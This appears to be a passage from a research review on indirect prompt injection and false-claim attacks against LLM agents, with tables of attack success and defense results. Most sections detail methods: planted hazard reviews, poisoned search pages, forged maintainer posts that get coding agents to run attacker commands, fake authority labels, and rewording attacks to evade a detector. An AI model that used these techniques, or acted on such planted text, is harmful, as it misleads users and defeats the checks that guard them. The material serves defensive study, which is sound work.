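Companies add their own instructions and safeguards to the models they sell, so results from a model without them may not apply to the products. Zendel and colleagues put a page with planted reviews online and asked four browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack.

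| Browser agent | Hazard reviews | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 60% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |

The hazard had a clear advantage on Edge and Comet. On Codex, the result was four successes to none, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in ten. The experiment used a single page from one service, so it shows that the attack can work on commercial products but not how often it would.

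A browser agent reads whatever page the user has open. Other assistants first search a collection, and the planted reviews have no effect unless the search finds them. Zendel and colleagues tested this with nine or ten pages of reviews for each of two services, where two of the pages contained false reviews. With a search method that matches words, the attack succeeded on 30–57% of questions, depending on how many pages the search returned. With a method that matches meaning, it succeeded on 1–31%. Once a poisoned page reached the model, the attack succeeded 49–66% of the time in every setting with enough cases to measure. The rate was 98% when the same model received the page with the false reviews directly, perhaps because there were no clean pages from a search to dilute them.

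### Requiring corroboration

Zendel and colleagues then tried to block the attack at the acceptance step by adding an instruction to the agent's system prompt. Under this instruction, a safety claim counts as unverified if it appears in only a small minority of the sources, or if the accounts making it are too alike in wording, timing or story. The agent may mention an unverified claim, but must find independent support for the claim before discarding a provider because of it.

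They tested the rule on three models and three services, with 150 answers per model. The figures are percentages of all answers.

| Model | Success without rule | Success with rule | Provider disqualified without rule | Provider disqualified with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 64.7 | 0.7 | 83.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7 | 1.3 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 88.0 | 8.7 | 99.3 | 11.3 |
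| All three | 68.4 | 3.6 | 90.9 | 4.0 |

The agents still cited the invented hazard in 98.4% of answers, compared with 99.8% before, but they mostly stopped acting on it. An instruction aimed at disqualification removed nearly all of the attack's success, which is better evidence for the disqualification route than the judge's labels alone.

The instruction also warns the agent that reviews may contain coordinated or promotional claims, and the experiment does not test this warning separately from the rule. A general warning probably does little by itself. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), telling agents to judge independently and assess information before relying on it reduced acceptance of false claims only from 84.4% to 79.7%. That study used a different task and model, but the contrast suggests that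 an agent needs to know which inference not to draw and what evidence would justify it.

Because the rule is so precise, it covers accidents, illness, negligence and missing licences, but not false endorsements or comparisons. Zendel and colleagues tested it only against hazards, and their attacker kept posting the same reviews after the rule was in place. A real attacker could use more accounts and more varied wording to make the hazard look corroborated. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) points out that repeated reviews can distort a ranking without adding any evidence, so agents may be easy to fool in this way. The rule also holds back a true warning from a single witness until there is support for it. Zendel and colleagues did not measure how often that would leave a traveller with a dangerous provider.

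### Plain reasons and persuasive ones

The hazard reviews combine a false claim with a story that supports it, so they cannot show how much the story adds. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the claim fixed and varied only the reason. It tested 14 models that judge whether an answer to a question about an image is correct. The models always saw the image, so they could check the answer.

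When wrong answers came without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of them on average. A plain justification lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 points and step-by-step reasoning by 13.8. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques lowered it by 12.5, so deliberate persuasion had no advantage over an ordinary explanation. Three models, two of them also judges, rated how rhetorical the arguments were, and these ratings had no correlation with the size of the effect across techniques. Threats, rated most rhetorical, lowered the rejection rate by 15.2 points, and dense information, rated least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4.

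The explanation had to fit the answer. Generic text formatted as an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. This rules out extra length or an explanatory format as the main cause.

Explanations also made judges accept more correct answers, so they might have improved judgment overall. Cai and colleagues checked this with signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to accept. If W is the rejection rate for wrong answers, C the rejection rate for correct ones, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, then

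d′ = z(W) − z(C)
c = ½ [z(W) + z(C)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means that the judge accepts answers more readily. Without explanations, the average rates were W = 42.4% and C = 23.3%, so d′ = 0.54 and c = −0.46. With plain justifications, they were 29.7% and 12.6%, so d′ = 0.61 and c = −0.84. The judges became much more willing to accept answers but hardly any better at discriminating. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the measures for each judge and then averaged them, with no clear change in d′. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so checking only accuracy would miss most of the damage.

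The eight open models used as judges lost about 20 points on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. Judges reversed even confident verdicts, accepting 36–39% of the answers they had marked "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text was generic.

People respond to reasons too. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people and 17 models to rate how plausible everyday answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o wrote a reason for and a reason against each answer. The reasons only described circumstances that might make the answer more or less likely, without adding evidence.

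On questions about social situations, a supporting reason raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points among people and 0.88 among OpenAI's models. A reason against lowered the ratings of correct answers by 1.39 points among people and 1.70 among the models. Correct answers start with higher ratings, so their ratings can drop further, but reasons against generally had the larger effect even after Palta and colleagues accounted for the starting rating. The length of the reason made little difference. A supporting reason for a correct answer raised the models' ratings but lowered people's. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it.

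Negative reasons sway models more than positive ones, which is consistent with the gap between the hazard reviews and simple praise for LocalGems. This would also help attacks like the lie about Aldmoor.

An attacker can also supply a false rule for a decision. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) left the task unchanged but planted invented criteria for it, for example that only emails with active links count as spam. The planted text also included worked reasoning that applied the criteria to the email and reached the wrong answer. On Qwen3-4B, this reversed 89.9% of correct judgments about toxic comments, 78.2% about film reviews and 92.7% about spam. The criteria alone reversed 61.6%, 35.3% and 59.2%. The reasoning seems to add a great deal, but it also made the planted text almost four times as long and stated the attacker's conclusion, so the reasoning alone does not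 explain the difference.

Reasons can also make commands more effective. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) describes an attack that gets an agent to call a tool it should not use. The basic text worked in 12.4% of attempts. Adding a justification raised the success rate to 29.8%, about as much as adding pressure (27.1%) or a cue for when to act (26.0%). Each of these three figures comes from the best of several versions, so they all overstate the typical effect.

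A reason may not need to be plausible if the model mistakes it for its own. When Ye and colleagues forged passages of a model's reasoning, absurd excuses such as the user's lucky coin worked about as well as sensible ones. Reviews and explanations from outside don't benefit from that mistake, and the failure of mismatched explanations in the image study suggests that they have to make some sense.

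### Carrying a false belief into later tasks

A false claim can do more damage if it also influences later decisions. Yu and colleagues studied this with groups of six agents. One agent promoted a made-up claim through messages and articles on a simulated web, and the other five discussed it for ten rounds. Each claim assigned something nonexistent to a category, such as a fictional product to a product range. Without supporting material, the models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims. After the discussions, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could talk to each other.

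The researchers then asked the agents to recommend three members of the category. The invented item appeared in between 13.1% and 75.8% of answers, with the two Claude models least affected and Qwen3-32B most. The researchers also silenced the agent that had started the rumour halfway through, which made almost no difference to acceptance, but its articles stayed online and the agents could use what they had read when making recommendations. The results therefore show that planted evidence keeps influencing agents after its author is silenced, but they are weaker evidence on whether a belief survives without the planted articles.

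The simulated web also contained no page that contradicted the claims at the start. This may be why the Qwen models' acceptance rate reached 82.4% even for impossible claims, compared with 97.8% for highly plausible ones.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) provides better evidence that a stored belief can cause later errors. In the study, agents kept written notes while playing in a simulated world. One agent wrongly noted that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this note from a copy of the agent, the copy built significantly taller towers. The comparison isolates the effect of the belief, although it is a single case and the agent invented the falsehood itself.

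A model's stated position only imperfectly predicts what it will do. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral and safety questions, had another model try to persuade them, and asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a position. After the other model tried to persuade them with information, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases and its action in 43.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 27.2% and its action in 37.8%. Stated positions shifted early in the conversation, while actions kept shifting as it went on.

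These actions all concerned the subject of the persuasion. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion also affects unrelated work. They argued with an agent about a topic such as online privacy, then gave it a programming or web research task. On web research, agents given the persuasive argument spent 56% longer and visited 16.3% more sites than agents given neutral text.

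The comparison with neutral text overstates the effect of persuasion. Web research took an average of 95.9 seconds after persuasion, 61.5 after neutral text and 83.1 with no earlier conversation. The number of sites was almost the same after persuasion as with no conversation, so the neutral text may have been what changed the agents' behaviour. The shift was similar whether or not the agent had changed its mind, and agents that were easier to persuade did not reliably show larger shifts.

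Jeong and colleagues then skipped the argument and told the agent that it believed or disbelieved a claim before giving it the research task. Agents assigned the belief made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for agents assigned disbelief and 4.3 for a neutral group. An assigned belief can evidently change how an agent works. But because the agents were told just before the task, this result does not show that a belief acquired through persuasion would last long enough to have the same effect.

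## False claims and commands compared under the same conditions

False claims do not always work better than commands. In tests by Zendel and colleagues, invented hazards did slightly worse than commands, although the reviews mixed the claim with a story and a recommendation. Two other studies from 2026 make a more controlled comparison. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) edited one page in a set of search results and left the rest unchanged. *Beyond Instruction Override*, by a team at Amazon, planted different texts that all supported the same wrong decision.

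### Why the outcome has to stay fixed

The outcome an attacker wants affects how often an attack works, whatever its wording. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a workshop announcement from some planning notes. If the notes contain a command to print an unrelated word, obeying it means abandoning the task, whereas obeying a command to move the starting time from 10 to 11 still produces something that looks like the announcement. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) tested both kinds of outcome on seven models, using only commands. With three attempts per task, outcomes close to the user's task succeeded more often on every model. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, which is specially trained to resist injected commands, attacks succeeded on 3.2% of tasks when the goal was a fixed outcome and on 36.7% when it was an error in an otherwise normal answer.

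An attacker who uses a false claim usually wants a small change of this kind, because the claim works by giving the task a wrong input. If an experimenter compares the claim with a command to do something unrelated to the task, the claim may work better only because the attacker's goal is less conspicuous.

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with three false compliance alerts on web pages with the same design. Two alerts ordered the agent to change a record. The agent checked them against other sources and refused both times, although it once quoted the attacker's value in its warning. The third alert only stated that an identifier did not match the live system, and the agent repeated this as a serious finding in a report to a vice president. The paper concludes that imperative phrasing triggers the model's defenses and declarative phrasing bypasses them.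 But it compared only three cases, and the attacks also differed in what they required of the agent. The orders required it to alter a record, while the statement only required it to pass on a finding, which an agent writing an incident report should normally do.

### One edited page among fixed search results

Caville and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked lists, such as the top five restaurants in a large city or the top three operators of a wildlife tour. They saved the pages each model found, then supplied the same pages in the same order every time, editing only one page. In 160 replays of the unedited pages, the business they wanted to promote never came first.

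An attacker model generates the edits in a loop. It receives the page and one permitted technique, such as adding a false entry to a list of frequently asked questions, and proposes an edit. The target model then produces a new ranking, and a judge model returns the business's position to the attacker. The attacker starts again from the clean page until the business ranks first or the attacker has made 20 attempts. Of 124 trials, 12 succeeded on the first attempt and 62 within 20 attempts.

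In one run, broad praise in the titles of links earned a wildlife tour operator only an honourable mention. The attacker then imitated the review counts that the model had cited for competitors, and the operator rose to second place, with the caveat that it "markets itself as" top-rated. When the attacker repeated the claim across many links, the operator dropped off the list. Without the repetition, it came first, and the model's answer presented the invented rating as a fact.

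To compare techniques, Caville and colleagues measured how far the business moved:

gain = (ρ₀ − ρ*) / (L − 1), limited to the range from −1 to 1

Here L is the length of the list, ρ₀ the business's original rank and ρ* its best rank in up to 20 attempts. A business missing from the list gets rank L + 1. In a list of five, a missing business that reaches first place has a gain of (6 − 1)/4, which the limit reduces to 1. Reaching second place gives (6 − 2)/4, which is also 1, so a full score does not always mean first place.

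This section compares claims and commands using techniques that put their text in the same kind of place and encode it in the same way. The table gives the mean gain, with the number of trials in brackets.

| Where the text appears | Claims | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 0.958 (12) | 0.208 (12) |
| Link titles and image descriptions | 0.562 (8) | 0.146 (12) |
| Link titles and image descriptions, encoded as Base64 | 0.500 (4) | 0.375 (8) |

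In visible text, claims brought the business to first place in 10 of 12 trials, and commands did so in 2. One of the three visible commands told the model not to recommend a rival, which promotes the business only indirectly. Excluding that command raises the mean gain for commands to 0.281, still far below the mean gain for claims.

Link titles and image descriptions allow a closer comparison, because Caville and colleagues used them for both claims and commands against rivals. A claim that a rival often cancels produced a mean gain of 0.375, compared with 0.063 for an order not to recommend the rival, over four trials each. The advantage of claims is much weaker with Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. One of the two encoded commands produced the same ranks as the encoded claim in all four settings.

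The twelve trials are also weaker evidence than twelve independent trials would be, because they test three techniques in the same four settings (two questions on each of two models). Claims in visible text had a higher mean gain than commands in all four settings, but this would happen by chance one time in sixteen if the two were equally effective.

Both models come from Anthropic, because Caville and colleagues found no other provider whose interface let them capture pages and replay them exactly. The scores record the best of up to 20 attempts, so they compare the best claims and commands the attacker model found, not typical ones. When Caville and colleagues replayed the successful edits in new sessions, the business came first 93.6% of the time on Haiku and 58.3% on Sonnet.

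The commands were also conspicuous because they all imitated system messages, and Sonnet sometimes identified them as embedded instructions. A less obvious command, like the purchasing notice for Corvane, might have succeeded more often.

Most of the claims already contained the answer the model was meant to give. An invented editors' list with the business at the top has the same form as the list the user wants, so the model only has to copy it. The lie about Aldmoor's certificate, however, requires the assistant to draw its own conclusion. The closest equivalent to that lie in these trials is the complaint about cancellations, which produced a mean gain of 0.375, half the 0.750 from direct praise in the same place.

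### An attack defined by authority

The Amazon study starts with a definition because researchers disagree about whether a false claim can be an injection. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) reserves the term for embedded instructions and classes an attack as misinformation if false information leads an agent to choose a malicious tool.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, argue that even an attack phrased as a command cannot be recognized by its wording. One of them examined all 45 injected tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and for each found a plausible situation in which a real user would ask for the same action. Forwarding a security code, for example, may be theft if a stranger asks for it in a message but routine if the account's owner does. They therefore define indirect injection as an agent following a command from someone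 with no authority to give it.

*Beyond Instruction Override* extends this definition from commands to any influence on a decision. Planted text is an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to settle. Every case in the benchmark has to meet three conditions:

- The attacker controls text that the agent reads during its task, and writes it using only invention or information available to someone in the attacker's role.
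- The user's request fixes the decision or names a record or procedure that settles it, and the attacker wants a different result.
- The agent would cause a specific harm if it accepted the text.

In the study's main example, a buyer on an online marketplace reports a damaged item. The user tells the agent to resolve the dispute and base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. In the submitted evidence, the buyer claims $1,074.99. That claim is an injection even if it contains no instruction, because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had only asked for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a lie about the damage would be misinformation, since the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

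An agent can reject the false amount by checking who has the right to set it, but it usually needs independent evidence to detect a lie from the proper source.

In the valve example, the forum post about Aldmoor's certificate is an injection if the buyer has said that the supplier register settles whether a certificate is valid. Users often don't specify this. The Amazon team excluded such cases from the benchmark but accepts that some may still be injections. The travel reviews are also hard to classify because nobody told the agent which source should settle whether a tour was safe.

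A named authority also gives the agent a place to look up the right answer. This may be one reason the benchmark's attacks succeeded in only 17.0% of runs without a defense, much less often than the hazard reviews did.

### Six ways to inflate a refund

The benchmark has 90 cases in three simulated workplaces: a company's office software, an open-source code project and a marketplace. Within each case, only the planted text changes, while the task, the attacker, the text's location and the harmful outcome stay the same. The variations come from a standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty, in which an agent acts on its beliefs about its objective (U), the rule for choosing an action (π), the consequences of actions (T), the available actions (A), the meaning of its observations (O) and the current state of the world (s). Each text targets one of these beliefs and has to justify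 the harmful outcome through that belief alone.

The table applies all six attack types to the refund. The success rates are percentages across the whole benchmark, averaged over five models with no defense. The last column covers only the 37 cases that have attacks of every type.

| Belief | Planted text in the refund case | Success, all cases | Success, 37 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Orders a refund of $1,074.99 | 15.0 | 9.4 |
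| Decision rule | States that policy adds the $175 repair cost to refunds for damaged items | 21.2 | 15.0 |
| Consequences | States that a smaller refund will lead the buyer's bank to reverse the payment | 13.7 | 11.3 |
| Available actions | States that the system cannot process a smaller refund for this dispute | 19.0 | 17.6 |
| Reading of observations | States that the displayed $899.99 leaves out a $175 repair allowance | 12.4 | 12.5 |
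| Current state | States that the authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6 | 21.8 |

Attacks that used false beliefs about the decision rule, the available actions or the current state succeeded more often on average than attacks on the objective, but only the difference for the decision rule is clear. That difference was 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.4), while the difference for the current state was 3.6 points (−3.4 to 10.9). Texts that combined several reasons succeeded 21.8% of the time, hardly more than a false rule alone.

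The averages for all cases also cover different sets of cases for different attack types, because not every belief offers a plausible route to every harmful outcome. Attacks on available actions, for instance, exist for only 54 cases. In the 37 cases with all six types, false states were the most successful and attacks on the objective were the least, with a gap of 12.4 points. This comparison is fairer but uses fewer cases, and the study gives no interval for the gap.

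Success depends a lot on whether the attacker wants to change a discrete value in a tool call, such as an amount or an access level, or text that the agent writes, such as an email. Attacks on the objective succeeded in 9.4% of runs when they targeted a value and 22.9% when they targeted text. False states had the opposite pattern, with 23.3% for values and 12.7% for text, although the interval for that difference just includes zero. An agent may treat a request to mention something in an email as ordinary, but check a requested amount against the record. A false state may pass that check because the value it supplies looks as if it came from a record.

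Results varied in another marketplace case, in which a buyer wants to return a used camera that takes 8.2 pictures per second instead of the advertised 20. Under platform policy, such measurements count as objective evidence, and the seller plants text to get the refund denied. The study describes one text of each available type, which the team ran once on each of the five models. An order to deny the refund and a warning that the decision would be reversed both failed on all five. A claim that the agent could not accept measurements from outside a laboratory worked on one model, a claim that the buyer had measured a slower shutter mode worked on two, and an invented report from the manufacturer's service centre worked on three. A long text that gave several reasons to reject the buyer's testing method failed on all five.

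The service centre's report is far longer and more detailed than the order, so its success could come from the detail. To test this, the team added supporting text to the original attacks. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, attacks on the objective generally remained among the least effective, so extra detail does not seem to explain the whole difference.

The selection of texts may also favour claims. A judge model discarded texts that did not justify the harmful outcome on their own. It removed 63 of 270 texts about consequences and 22 of 246 about observations, but none about the objective. The remaining claims are therefore stronger than the average claim the team wrote, an advantage the attacks on the objective did not have.

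The agents' responses may help explain why orders are less effective. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed runs by GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded how they responded to the planted text. When Sonnet 4.5 explicitly resisted an attack on its objective, it described the text as manipulation 69.2% of the time. Both models described the text this way least often when it gave false states or false readings of observations. But in nearly all the runs where they resisted an attack of any kind, they cited the source that the user had named, so they could reject a false claim without recognising it as an attack.

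### What the defenses caught

The team ran the same attacks against several defenses. Spotlighting marks tool output so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and Sandwich repeats the user's request after each tool result. Two additions to the system prompt rank sources by trust, one in general terms and the other by naming each workplace's authoritative sources. DRIFT uses a model to remove suspected injections from tool results, and its full version also checks tool calls against a plan. Progent checks calls against a policy that a model writes for the task. ARGUS allows a call that changes something only if the user's request or apparently clean content supports it. CaMeL requires important values, such as an amount, to come from trusted fields.

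The table gives attack success for each type and the share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack, all in percent.

| Defense | All attacks | Objective | Rule | Consequences | Actions | Observations | State | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 15.0 | 21.2 | 13.7 | 19.0 | 12.4 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Spotlighting | 15.6 | 12.7 | 19.0 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 | 98.7 |
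| Sandwich | 10.4 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 98.5 |
| General trust ranking | 12.8 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 15.1 | 99.6 |
| Trust ranking with named sources | 8.9 | 7.2 | 10.9 | 6.8 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 11.6 | 99.3 |
| DRIFT, removal only | 6.6 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 98.0 |
| DRIFT, full version | 7.0 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 88.9 |
| Progent | 15.4 | 12.4 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 17.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 | 74.9 |
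| ARGUS | 9.8 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 12.3 | 78.9 |
| CaMeL | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

DRIFT's removal step reduced the success of attacks on the objective by 84%, but reduced the success of false states by only 35% and false observations by 23%. These gaps are clear, unlike most of the differences without a defense. With DRIFT, false states succeeded 9.7 points more often than attacks on the objective (interval 5.9 to 14.0). In the runs the team examined, DRIFT fully removed 78–85% of the attacks on the objective but only 26–34% of the false states and observations. The false states and observations that remained were about as effective as without a defense.

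False claims about consequences and available actions were nearly as unsuccessful against DRIFT as attacks on the objective. DRIFT seems to detect text that pushes the agent toward an action, even without giving an order, and to miss text that only describes how things are. Rewording a command as a statement is therefore not enough to avoid such a filter.

The team also rewrote the attacks to avoid a similar detector, which was given the planted text and its surroundings but not the user's request. Its detection rate fell from 98.9% to 74.3% for attacks on the objective and from 66.3% to 31.9% for false states. When the team ran the rewritten attacks against DRIFT on four models, false states still succeeded more often (9.8%) than attacks on the objective (2.4%). The rewriting did not use feedback from DRIFT, so an attacker who targeted DRIFT directly might do better with either kind.

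Progent barely reduced attack success, and the small difference could be due to chance. It checks which tools an agent may call and with what kinds of arguments, but in the refund case the agent needs the refund tool, and only the amount is wrong. In the runs the team examined, Progent blocked 6–8% of the harmful calls, and the full version of DRIFT blocked at most 10%. Progent also stopped the agents from completing about a fifth of the tasks they could do without it.

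CaMeL was the only defense that kept the success rate of every type of attack below 2%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of their tasks without an attack. Some of its protection probably comes from the agents doing so little, since an agent that issues no refunds can't issue a wrong one. The researchers adapted the runtime defenses to their own agent and wrote CaMeL's policies themselves, so the original systems might perform differently.

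Naming the authoritative sources in the system prompt roughly halved attack success without preventing the agents from completing their tasks. The researchers warn that it may work less well elsewhere, because the prompt gives the agents the same principles that decide the benchmark's cases. Spotlighting did little, since marking a text as data gives the model no reason to doubt it. GLM-5 followed false readings of observations in 18.6% of the examined runs with spotlighting and 7.1% without it, though the sample was small.

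### Wording and target

These results do not isolate the effect of phrasing a text as an order rather than a statement, because the Amazon team classified each text by the belief it targets and let the grammar vary. People who checked 225 of the texts agreed with the assigned target in 96.4% of cases, but this confirms only the targets. For example, a text that targets the objective can be a statement that the purpose of the case is to refund $1,074.99, and a text that gives a false reading of an observation can be an order to treat $899.99 as the amount before repairs. Damianakis and Psounis's catalogue of injections likewise includes instructions phrased as descriptions of what the assistant does.

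The trials by Caville and colleagues separate statements from commands, but every command also imitates a system message. The large gap they found is compatible with the smaller, less certain one in the Amazon study because the comparisons differed. Caville and colleagues compared a conspicuous command with a ready-made answer, while in the Amazon study both statements and commands had to override a source the user had named.

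*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites a test by Thornton in which planted comments falsely stating that a piece of code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing it. Being able to examine the code themselves may have helped the models, although being able to see the image did not protect most of the judges tested by Cai and colleagues.

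An experimenter could separate the effect of wording from the effect of the targeted belief by writing each of the six texts once as an order and once as a statement, with the same length and level of detail. If orders did worse whatever belief they targeted, the imperative wording would explain the difference. If both versions of a false state got past DRIFT equally often, a defense that looks for commands would be checking the wrong feature.

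## How the delivery channel changes what a model believes

In the refund and search experiments, the planted text changed while its channel stayed the same. To measure the channel's effect, an experimenter has to do the reverse and deliver the same claim through different channels. This is difficult because moving a claim from a tool result into ordinary text changes several things at once. A tool result has its own role marker, answers a particular call, occupies a fixed place in the conversation, and often contains exactly what the user told the model to fetch.

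### One false record delivered in several ways

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) gives an example of why the channel might matter. An agent guesses that a customer is on the enterprise plan and saves the guess. Four days later, in a new session, the agent looks the customer up and gets the guess back as a record with an identifier and a timestamp. Nobody has checked the guess, but it now looks like something the agent found in a database.

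Bronder ran three small studies of this effect in August 2026, all on Claude Opus 5. The model had to say which of three colour codes belonged to an item with a meaningless name, or abstain. The correct code never appeared in the conversation. In the first two studies, the user told the model to retrieve a particular record, and the conversation continued with a tool result and then a statement by the assistant. Either the tool result or the assistant's statement gave the item a false code, and the other concerned a different item.

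| Study | Where the false code appeared | How often the model gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| 1 | Assistant's statement | 0 of 22 |
| 1 | Tool result | 14 of 24 |
| 1 | Tool result marked as unchecked | 15 of 24 |
| 2 | Assistant's statement | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | Tool result | 7 of 24 |
| 3 | Tool result | 57 of 60 |
| 3 | Plain text that the user had announced | 60 of 60 |

The first study suggested that models treat tool results as more authoritative than ordinary text, and the second study found the same gap between the two channels. If the channels were equally effective, a gap at least as large as the second study's would arise by chance only about once in 200 attempts.

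But the assistant's statement was a poor comparison, since it had no more effect than making no claim. The tool result was the specific record the user had asked for, while the statement was an unrequested remark with no stated basis, which the model might have ignored in any channel.

The third study compared the channels more fairly. The user announced two records in advance and told the model to inspect both. The records arrived in the same message with the same fields, one as a tool result and the other as plain text. The model now accepted the plain-text claim every time, so a claim doesn't need to come from a tool to be accepted. The tool result's advantage in the first two studies may have come from the user's request for that result.

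This does not prove that the two channels are equally effective. The plain text succeeded in every trial, so the tool result could not have had a higher success rate. The plain text was also closer to the question, because the provider's format requires the tool result to come first in the message. The sample was small and the results were unstable. The tool result's success rate halved between the first two studies, four days apart, for no known reason. In the first study, the model accepted one of the three colour codes 8 times out of 8 and another 2 times out of 8.

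Accepting the false code was also reasonable, because the user had pointed to the record and nothing contradicted it. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a reliable tool for checking the code. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code.

Marking the record as unchecked may have made the model more cautious about true and false records alike. In the first study, the model accepted 18 of 36 marked records and 25 of 36 ordinary ones, although a difference of this size could be chance. These counts include 12 trials of each kind in which the record happened to be correct, because the model could not tell them from the others. For false codes alone, the marking seems to have made no difference, with 15 accepted against 14.

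### Forging a trusted record

If a model relies on the records its user has pointed to, an attacker can try to make planted text look like one of them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. They divide what an agent reads into its instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. In an email, the sender's address is trusted data because the mail service fills it in, while the body is untrusted because anyone can write it. The attacker adds a text A to the untrusted data. With ‖ meaning "with this text added", the two kinds of attack are

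instruction injection: LLM(I, (T, U ‖ A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ A, (T, U))
data injection: LLM(I, (T, U ‖ A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T ‖ A, U))

The left sides are identical because in both cases the attacker can only write untrusted data. The right sides show what the model's output resembles. The model responds as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions in an instruction injection, and part of the trusted data in a data injection. In the valve example, an attacker could carry out a data injection by formatting a forum post so that the assistant reads part of it as an entry in the supplier register.

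The attack imitates the layout a tool uses to separate records or fields. A conventional program would treat the imitation as more of the email's text, but a language model can treat even an imperfect imitation as the start of a new record. Choi and colleagues tested six models on questions about structured data, such as who wrote the first comment. Complete forged records succeeded 31–43% of the time and incomplete ones 12–20%. On simplified web pages, forged buttons succeeded 33–100% of the time, depending on the model.

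The attacks also worked on products. A review on a shopping page could make three browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click a button chosen by the attacker when the user had only asked for a summary of the reviews. On Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, a comment in a software project could include a forged post by a maintainer. The user had told the agent to apply only a maintainer's fix, and the agent ran the attacker's command because it appeared to be that fix. These coding agents asked for approval first, but they used the forged post to explain the command, so the user would see a plausible reason to agree. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the browser attack because it labels page elements with random codes that an attacker can't predict.

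Naming an authoritative source roughly halved attack success in the Amazon study, but it did not prevent the attack in the maintainer example. The user had named the right authority and the agent tried to follow it. The rule failed because the model itself had to work out which text came from that authority.

Choi and colleagues then compared defenses on an agent running GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The table gives the percentage of 108 data injections that succeeded in each case.

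| Defense | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Screens incoming text for injected commands | 50.0 |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4 |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the agent's actions before it reads outside data | 40.7 |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to the name of each field | 28.7 |
| CaMeL without policies | Keeps outside data away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0 |
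| CaMeL, normal version | Also tracks where values came from and applies policies to them | 23.1 |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against a policy | 22.2 |
| CaMeL, strict version | Also tracks indirect influence | 0.0 |

Instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time in any of these setups, and 0.2% with no added defense. The gap between these rates and those for data injections shows that protection against injected commands does not extend to forged data. Prompt Guard detected 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the data injections. Data injection may not be inherently hundreds of times as effective, however, because the instruction injections came from a public benchmark published in 2024, and GPT-5.2's training may have covered similar attacks, whereas Choi and colleagues wrote the data injections themselves.

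AlignmentCheck had little to detect because the agent was still doing the user's task, but with the wrong data. It flagged 14 of the 108 attacks and gave the correct reason for only one. Random field names stopped attacks that had to forge a particular field, but not those that added an item to a list. An agent adding up a month's payments, for example, could still include a fake one.

CaMeL's strict version stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 86.5% without a defense to 36.5%. The normal version's code dropped the label marking a value as untrusted when a model extracted that value from a tool result, so the policies no longer applied to it.

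### Imitating the system's own labels

Applications often attach labels to the documents they retrieve, such as whether a source is verified or whether the model may quote it. Zhu (2026), in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, tested what happens when a document contains labels like these that its author made up. The made-up labels falsely mark the document as having some authority or permission, but they contain no instructions.

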